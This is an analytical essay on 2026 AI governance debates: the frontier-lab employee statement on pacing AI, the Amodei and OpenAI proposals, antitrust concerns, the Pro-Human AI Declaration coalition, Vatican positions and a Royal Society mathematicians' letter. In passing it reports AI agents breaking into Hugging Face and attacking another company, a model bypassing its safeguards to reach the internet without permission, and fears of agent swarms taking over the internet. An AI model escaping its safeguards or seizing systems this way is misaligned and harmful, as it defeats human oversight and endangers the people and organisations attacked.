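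In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the 2023 pause letter did harm, called this statement masterfully worded. People who disagreed about what should happen next could all support preparing for a possible slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI believed that survival required a coordinated slowdown, and Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought that even an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be urgent. Their colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping. Dean Ball, who had attacked the superintelligence statement as unenforceable, signed this one after joining OpenAI. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

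Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thought the statement's wording was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20 per cent chance of collapse or one above 90 per cent, somebody would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the commutes the bridge made possible. Soares also suspected that "emerging risks" would make readers think of hacked companies, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was necessary.

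*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), akrolsmir's copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatories by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The list had 1,224 a day later, 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it on 2 August, and 1,386 by 19 September. More than four fifths of the September total had signed by the first evening, and few people joined during the public alarm that month. Colleagues could easily expose a false name, but outsiders had to trust the organisers about the anonymous signatories.

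Nearly half of the first day's signatories worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than employees overall. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, added his name later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence are the only chief executives among the first twenty names on the list. Those twenty do not include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis or Elon Musk, and Mowshowitz found Musk's company xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

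OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely. One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that employee letters work by putting pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff helped get Altman reinstated in 2023. This one was addressed to a government, which the reader thought unlikely to share control of a military technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, answered that they know they lack expertise and that credible public warnings make it easier for them to justify acting.

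### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon signed the July statement while working at Anthropic. In September he resigned and accused Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes him as writing that the developers themselves "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

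Days later, on 12 September, Amodei agreed with much of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In July he had asked for the option to slow down, and now he wanted to use it, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He admitted that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

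Amodei also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to fix their dangers then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

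His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although Anthropic could remove sensitive information. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) called this a serious measure but pointed out that allowing outside observers is not the same as slowing down.

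The same day, Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier", and Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman promised OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

The third step would be hard to verify. Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and compared it to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express objected that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban treaty similarly left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

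### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for American legislation. Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They argued that people might be unable to control even a superintelligence that shared human values perfectly, if it were far beyond their understanding.

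| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | Models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities, and the use of powerful new models to build their successors | How far superintelligence may surpass people, with a limit that rises as safety methods and human abilities improve |
| How to measure it | Mandatory tests, with capability thresholds set by a regulator | Perplexity and other evaluations; the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor the model |
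| Who enforces it | Government agencies that can block training or release | Companies, through shared standards |
| If a company breaks the rules | Agencies can stop it, and it stays liable for harm caused by its carelessness | Not specified |

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4 and the model's perplexity is the inverse, 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its scores.

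OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that each company chooses its own way of breaking text into pieces for its language models. If a second model splits each of those three words in two and gives the whole passage the same probability, 1/64, its perplexity is only 2, although it predicts the text no better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures. Altman and Brockman left open where the first limit should be and who would verify it. Amodei still welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

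His own speed limit relies less on a measure of intelligence. A company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. That would allow at most about four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, however clever the models became. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, which gives researchers time to examine the model but hardly limits the pace yet, since it would allow 26 rounds a year. Somebody would still have to define "much more capable", because a company could otherwise avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

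Both companies had also stopped some of their own work. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said the delay was to improve the model's security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

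OpenAI paused work after accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding success, and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In September, it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models because one of them had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Altman and Brockman said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that a company that stops cannot know whether its rivals are equally careful.

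### Whether fear sells

Trent says Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing. He points out that Amodei's September essay appeared shortly after Coxon's resignation and a company report on how criminals were misusing its models, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The rise in Anthropic's share price gives the objection some support. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But they were recovering from a fall the week before. Amodei's essay also mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude had helped it write faster, and shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. The rise shows at most that investors didn't expect the delay to do Anthropic much harm.

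Marketing is a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Coxon no longer had a product to sell. A company that only wanted to look powerful would not need to let outsiders publish its failures, or to admit, as Amodei did, that poor filtering of broken training environments partly caused its own incidents. Outside evidence now also supports the insiders' main factual claim, that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. They attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself. That finding may well please investors, but it also makes the July statement look less like hype.

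### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually comes about this way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Amodei came close to admitting this in September, when he promised that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

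The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only rich companies can afford heavy regulation, and argues that the evaluators are unlikely to be independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which may make Accenture hesitate to publish bad news about its client.

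Amodei's November principles partly answer the charge of regulatory capture. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) explains that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small newcomer would be exempt until it caught up. The leader would reach each capability threshold first, and its rivals could gain on it while it proved its model safe. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and courts to hold companies liable even if they obey the rules, which someone seeking protection would be unlikely to request. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues more generally that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas companies, critics and the public are arguing about AI regulation openly.

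The suspicion is still reasonable. Anthropic wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A crackdown would make it harder for competitors to catch up. The public also can't easily check how much access evaluators have. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls embedded evaluators an excellent commitment but reports that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf complained in September that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish banks. Two months later Amodei asked for agencies that could block a model, which would address Karpf's complaint if Congress created them and they were willing to use that power.

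### Whether a joint slowdown would be legal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they condemn some kinds of agreement automatically, including price-fixing and bare promises among competitors to produce less. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could put a promise to slow AI development in that category, in which case even a compelling safety argument would probably not save it. The firm cites, among other precedents, a 1978 Supreme Court case against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that such bidding would lead to dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept public safety as a defence.

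Holland & Knight thinks companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each decided independently how fast to develop its models. An existing law on joint research partly protects such projects. Embedded evaluators carry even less legal risk, because each company can admit them without making an agreement with its rivals.

In September, Amodei asked for government mediation or a waiver of the competition rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggest another way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. A waiver could be abused, since executives allowed to discuss the pace of development could easily go on to discuss prices. Legislation would avoid this problem, because a company that obeys a limit set by Congress is not conspiring with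 its competitors. On this point, Amodei's November proposal is stronger than OpenAI's, which relies on standards agreed among companies and so comes closer to what the Sherman Act prohibits.

### What the warnings cost

The chief executives' signatures and essays are weak evidence that they are sincere, because the executives asked everyone to show restraint. In the pace-or-race game, even a developer that intends to race gains if its rivals slow down. OpenAI has declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but this requires no sacrifice until the company faces that choice.

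Most of the employees also risked little by signing, particularly once OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. Those who signed earlier risked more. The 267 anonymous signatories evidently thought signing publicly might harm them, but they avoided that risk by withholding their names.

The resignations are stronger evidence. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth, and few people would do that just for show. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world about ten weeks before its record share sale. Any Anthropic shares he still owned would have been worth more if he had kept quiet and the company had grown unhindered. But two resignations are little evidence of what their colleagues believe, since many thousands of them stayed.

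OpenAI's pauses were expensive, but a company that cares only about profit might also stop training to avoid lawsuits after its agents had attacked another company. The pauses are better evidence that OpenAI took its accidents seriously than that it would give anything up to prevent extinction.

Anthropic's delay is the most informative of the corporate actions, because no accident forced it and Anthropic did not make it conditional on anyone else's restraint. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival is three months, the delay could use up as much as half of it. But a company that is moving twice as fast as a year ago and loses six weeks is still moving about 1.8 times as fast. And Karpf had complained in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that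 Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The IPO raised about $81 billion on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay.

He has promised to extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January. A second postponement would cost more than the first, especially if OpenAI or Google had released a better model by then.

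## Alliances with unions, churches, conservatives and progressives

A government can make all the competing AI companies delay their models, which no single company can do. Elected governments also answer to voters, very few of whom are AI researchers. Castanet reports that after the pause letter failed, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked the heads of all the major American developers to sign the Statement on Superintelligence but didn't expect them to. He sympathised with them because they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going", but he wanted to stigmatise the AI race until the US government stepped in. He said the argument over AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds".

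New allies could offer the political reach and moral authority that scientists lacked. The unions in the AFL-CIO, the largest American labour federation, have nearly 15 million members, many of whom vote and campaign. Churches have congregations and a moral authority that few computer scientists would claim. Steve Bannon, whose programme *War Room* is popular with Donald Trump's supporters, can reach Republicans who would ignore a letter from professors. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has a similar following on the left.

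*"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) describes how FLI also appealed directly to voters, with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which were all due to elect a senator that November. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This gave FLI access to a party in power, though the work did not concern extinction.

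### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute had tried to combine the two kinds of concern before. Its list of letters includes one it published with the youth group Encode Justice in October 2023, which asked for three US policies to address what its title called "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 had a much wider range of backers.

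FLI prepared it in a series of workshops and a meeting in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January. About 90 people came to a Marriott hotel without knowing who else FLI had invited, according to a Verge article excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). FLI excluded the AI industry, whose executives had been prominent at its 2017 Asilomar meeting. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* attributes the decision to a feeling that companies had dominated earlier discussions.

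The meeting's website, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists the guests. They included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union and of the conservative Heritage Foundation, Joe Allen of *War Room*, an assistant pastor, and a mother whose son died after trying a "choking challenge" from social media. Several guests worked on extinction risk, including the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, also came. Attending did not commit anyone to endorsing the result.

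It is unclear how much the guests changed the text. A draft on the website labels the preamble as FLI's own work. The draft's principles are nearly identical to the published ones, except that one appears twice, which is probably why the news agency AFP, in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, counted 34 principles instead of 33. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the drafting, according to AIChief. She found that her union, which had been working on rules for AI in schools, and FLI had been "on parallel tracks".

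*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now has the support of 908 prominent people and 313 organisations. The organisations include Weingarten's union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. FLI kept the industry out of the meeting, but one signatory is Mustafa Suleyman, who in 2025 set up a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

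The published text groups the principles under five themes. Sorting them by the danger they mainly address gives a slightly different division:

| Main concern | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI or of humanity's future | 7 | A prohibition on superintelligence; off-switches; no AI that can copy itself or resist shutdown |
| Children, families and attachment to chatbots | 7 | Tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts; labels on AI-generated content |
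| Concentrated wealth and power | 6 | No monopolies; no bailouts; no undue company influence over regulation |
| Liberty, privacy and human agency | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Honesty and liability | 7 | Legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

The Declaration doesn't use the word "extinction". Its principle on superintelligence repeats the conditional prohibition in FLI's 2025 statement. Another, on "societal lock-in", opposes AI that would irreversibly limit humanity's control over its future. Such a limit would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition even if nobody died, but a reader who had never heard of existential risk could take the principle as a point about democracy.

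An endorsement of the Declaration is weak evidence that an organisation fears human extinction. A parents' group might sign because it supports the seven principles on children and families and doesn't object to the rest. The draft made this easier because signatories only needed to agree with the "spirit" of the principles.

The Declaration contains surprisingly little about jobs, given how many unions are in the coalition. The preamble warns that companies will replace people "in most jobs", but no principle would protect a particular worker from dismissal. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute added a statement backing the spirit of the principles and asking for eight further policies, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable, and stressed that the technology does not replace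 the knowledge and hands-on work that many jobs require. People who fear machines that outperform humans at nearly everything have a rather different picture of the future, but they and the Institute can both support an off-switch.

Stix and Maas had advised such coalitions to agree on concrete policies rather than principles. The Declaration contains both. An official could enforce a rule requiring companies to label AI-generated content, but would struggle to enforce one requiring AI to be "free from perverse private or authoritarian interests".

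Allies also change the emphasis of the message. The campaign group Ekō's petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), opens by accusing billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman of treating the world as a laboratory. It mentions AI wiping people out, but most of it is about surveillance, propaganda, energy bills and the very rich getting richer.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called for pacing, FLI brought nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom for what it called the Pro-Human Assembly. The programme listed the presidents of the AFL-CIO and the teachers' union, the Archbishop of San Francisco, and members of Congress from both parties, according to The National's *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (2026). WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported that parents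 whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also came.

The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reports that two congressmen from neighbouring Texas districts gave different reasons for being there. Greg Casar, a Democrat, wanted to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control". Chip Roy, a Republican, feared unemployment and said that God had given people dominion over the planet, so technology should be their tool and not the reverse.

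*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping of China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party and expel Chinese nationals from the laboratories. Bannon also told the audience, "We're not doomers". Both men distrusted the technology companies, whose owners Bannon called "oligarchs".

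The difference over China matters more than the difference over God or unemployment, because it concerns what the government should do. Cutting off China's chip supply might give the United States a long enough lead to slow down safely by itself for a while. It would probably also make China less willing to sign the treaty Sanders wants, or to admit the inspectors such a treaty would need. The two men shared a complaint but favored different policies, whereas in Sunstein's kind of agreement people support the same policy for different reasons.

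FLI had promised "several major announcements". The most widely reported was Sanders's plan to introduce a bill with Casar the following week, which he had announced earlier that month. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*), but Amodei's essay and the summer's incidents could equally explain her timing. In September, ten House members from both parties had also pressed their leaders to act faster on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Assembly is better evidence that an alliance already existed than that it changed any votes.

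The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the Declaration's prohibition is conditional. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill's definition covers any AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presented it as a progressive proposal.

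Bannon thought Congress was too slow and wanted executive action, which depended on Trump. The day before the Assembly, Trump had written that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX". A week after it, he told the UN that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", although he seems to have been using the word as a more flattering name for AI in general.

### The Vatican

The Vatican took an interest in AI well before Bannon did. In 2020 its Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which was about fairness and transparency. Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in his peace message for January 2024, and that June he urged G7 leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

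*Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence that two Vatican departments published with Pope Francis's approval in January 2025, contains the clearest Vatican text on extinction. In a paragraph about weapons, it mentions the worry of some AI researchers that the technology poses an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity, and concludes that the danger "demands serious attention". The paragraph treats extinction as a possible result of machines that kill, and offers no view on whether a superintelligence would escape human control. Most of the note concerns human dignity, work, education, relationships and truth.

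Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, compared AI to the industrial revolution when he explained his choice of name. An earlier pope, Leo XIII, had written the Church's founding text on the rights of workers. In September 2025, a group of experts and scholars from several faiths addressed *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) to Leo XIV and all global leaders, asking that people develop AI responsibly. Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

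In July the Vatican hosted a meeting on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, which Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes as an outgrowth of the encyclical. *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (Dumont, 2026) reports that more than 200 people took part, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and religious leaders. Their Rome Declaration asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). People can understand this danger to civilisation without a theory of superintelligence.

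The Vatican has supported the view that AI could threaten humanity's survival, mainly through war. It has not endorsed any estimate of how likely this is, and hosting a declaration is a weaker commitment than issuing one. The Future of Life Institute is still seeking the pope's support, and its November 2026 newsletter mentions a visit to Pope Leo.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

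FLI found other AI researchers the hardest people to recruit. Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru published a reply with Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They argued that the harms of AI come from the people and companies that deploy it, and that the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary. They said companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission, filling the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which says that people who predict doom and people who sell AI both exaggerate what the software can do.

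Critics who call existential risk a distraction make several charges. One is that frightening stories about the future crowd out public concern about the present. Another is that talk of a machine with its own goals excuses its makers from responsibility. A third is that legislators and foundations might divert time and money from discrimination or labour conditions to hypothetical systems.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried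 about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more than existential risks throughout.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. But people can tell a survey that they are very worried about two things, whereas a Senate committee has limited time and a foundation has limited money, and whatever they spend on superintelligence is not available for problems such as hiring software. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage. To test whether warnings of extinction divert resources from other AI problems, researchers would have to compare grants, hearings and laws before and after the warnings became common. They would have trouble separating the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which brought money and attention to every AI problem.

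The Declaration counts somewhat against the charge of distraction, since people who feared extinction used their money and contacts to promote 26 principles that mainly address other issues. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, endorsed the Declaration, though she had argued in 2023 that the greatest danger was the corporations controlling AI, not machines becoming conscious. FLI could reasonably worry about the opposite distraction, in which politicians pass popular rules on children's chatbots and consider the matter dealt with.

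The dispute still affects policy. Mark MacCarthy, who studies technology law at Georgetown University, told The National that the escapes of summer 2026 were caused by careless design and testing rather than greater capability. He wanted mandatory safety tests and liability, and thought a vague agreement to slow down could do more harm than good. Someone who accepts this explanation has reason to support the Declaration's principles on liability, but not a general slowdown.

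### Whether the alliance can stay bipartisan

Partisan sorting happens when voters adopt their party's view of an issue, so that a concern most people once shared becomes one party's concern. American opinion on climate change divided this way. A cross-party coalition on AI risk is partly an attempt to prevent the same split, by making sure that voters hear the warning from someone they already trust.

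An alliance between left and right can fail quickly, as it did in a group called Humans First. In March 2026, dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall to set aside their politics and oppose the technology companies. Joe Allen attended from the right, and one of the organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that exactly a month later the group relaunched itself as "grassroots conservatives" in favour of "an America First AI policy". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, whose organisation had held the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

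Spitfire News noted that organisers stressed their nonpartisanship at a Manhattan town hall while Trump supporters appeared throughout the group's social media. That is embarrassing for a progressive who came to the church hall, and perhaps a reason to avoid the next meeting. Conservatives run the same risk when they share a platform with Sanders. This mostly harms the allies, since FLI has no voters to lose, but it may also harm scientists who want officials to see them as impartial.

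The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) own polling suggests that concern was broad early in 2026. Its *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. Eighty per cent chose human control with strong oversight, while 10 per cent chose fast and lightly regulated AI. Sixty-nine per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Hardin describes the principles as extremely popular "across the political spectrum". G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads FLI, said at the New Orleans meeting that 95 per cent in both parties want AI regulated.

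FLI has an interest in these results, and it made participants choose between pairs of opposing statements, so anyone who wanted moderate regulation had to pick strong oversight or hardly any. But independent polling also found general unease, with about half of Republicans and half of Democrats telling the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans were more confident than Democrats that the government would regulate AI well.

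That gap could widen even if no one's fears change, because people who agree about a danger may still want their own party to handle it. By late September, Republican voters had heard their president call the danger a hoax, and the most prominent bill against superintelligence had come from two politicians on the left. FLI's poll was done in February, too early to show whether those voters came to share his view.

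## Endorsement by learned societies and what expert agreement does to opinion

Voters who ignore warnings from the other party might listen to a nonpartisan body. The obvious candidates are national academies, which elect eminent scientists as members, and professional societies, which represent a whole field. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, was founded in 1660 and has about 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members.

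Before an academy takes a position, it usually appoints a few members to review the evidence, sends their draft to other experts and asks its governing council to approve the result. Readers of an academy's report therefore know that somebody looked for mistakes, while readers of an open letter know only that some people were willing to sign it. The academy also has a reputation to protect, since ministers who received one bad report would trust the next one less. It can also bring ministers and experts together. A week before the British AI summit of November 2023, the Royal Society (2023) held an official preparatory meeting with scientists, technology experts and Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible for technology. The participants concentrated on near-term risks.

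An academy hesitates to endorse a position because its members share one reputation and often disagree. In 2005 the Royal Society joined ten other academies, including those of the United States, China and India, in calling for prompt action on climate change. The president of the American academy complained that the Royal Society had publicised the academies' careful text as an attack on the Bush administration. In 2010, 43 Fellows complained that the Society's own statements on climate change were too simple. Within months it published a new guide, which kept the main conclusion but separated what scientists agreed on from what they still debated. That dispute was about one of the best-supported findings in modern science, and experts agree much less about AI.

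### The mathematicians' letter

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who belonged to the Royal Society wrote to its president, the geneticist Paul Nurse. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and said that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, probably the most influential living mathematician, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry.

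The signatories wrote that within three months, the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from the level of a strong student in mathematics to solving open questions at the forefront of research. They said the models now matched top mathematicians in many parts of the subject and might soon surpass them. Times Higher Education quotes the signatories as calling it "highly likely" that the systems are comparably strong in other technical fields. Their examples were cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons, the development of biological and chemical agents, and targeted misinformation. They thought people must assume that progress in those fields would be just as fast.

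They concluded that nobody should dismiss former AI employees' warnings about extinction as hype, and that it might be too late to act by the time the danger was obvious to the public. They called the situation an emergency and asked the Society to use its influence to convey their view to government and the media.

In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), the Oxford mathematician Ben Green explained that mathematicians in particular should speak up because people kept asking whether the warnings were just companies promoting themselves, and mathematicians could see AI progress independently. Almost 200 researchers signed within about a day, and another 500 mathematicians eventually endorsed the letter.

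A conference followed, though Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that this was the response the signatories had in mind. Green organised it with Jon Keating, a vice-president of the Society. About 300 people filled the Society's London headquarters on 29 October, and at least 700 more watched online. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Green opened by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat". The speakers discussed how AI finds and checks proofs, who gets credit, and what will become of young researchers. Several worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would decide who could use the best systems and keep new mathematics behind paywalls. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no joint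 statement and no date for further talks with the companies.

The Society published a summary on 16 November. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, quotes a description of the summary as reflecting "the range of views expressed" about how mathematics may change. In its summary of an earlier meeting, on mathematics education, the Society noted that such notes do not represent its position. The signatories had asked the Society to warn the government, but it let them hold a meeting in its lecture hall instead. This is less surprising given that the original 42 signatories were about one in 40 of its members and all came from one discipline.

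### How far mathematics is a guide to other fields

The signatories' evidence about mathematics is excellent. A proof is either valid or not, they are among the few people who can judge which, and they had no product to sell. Later events also support them on the pace of progress. In October OpenAI published solutions to 377 of the hardest problems in mathematics.

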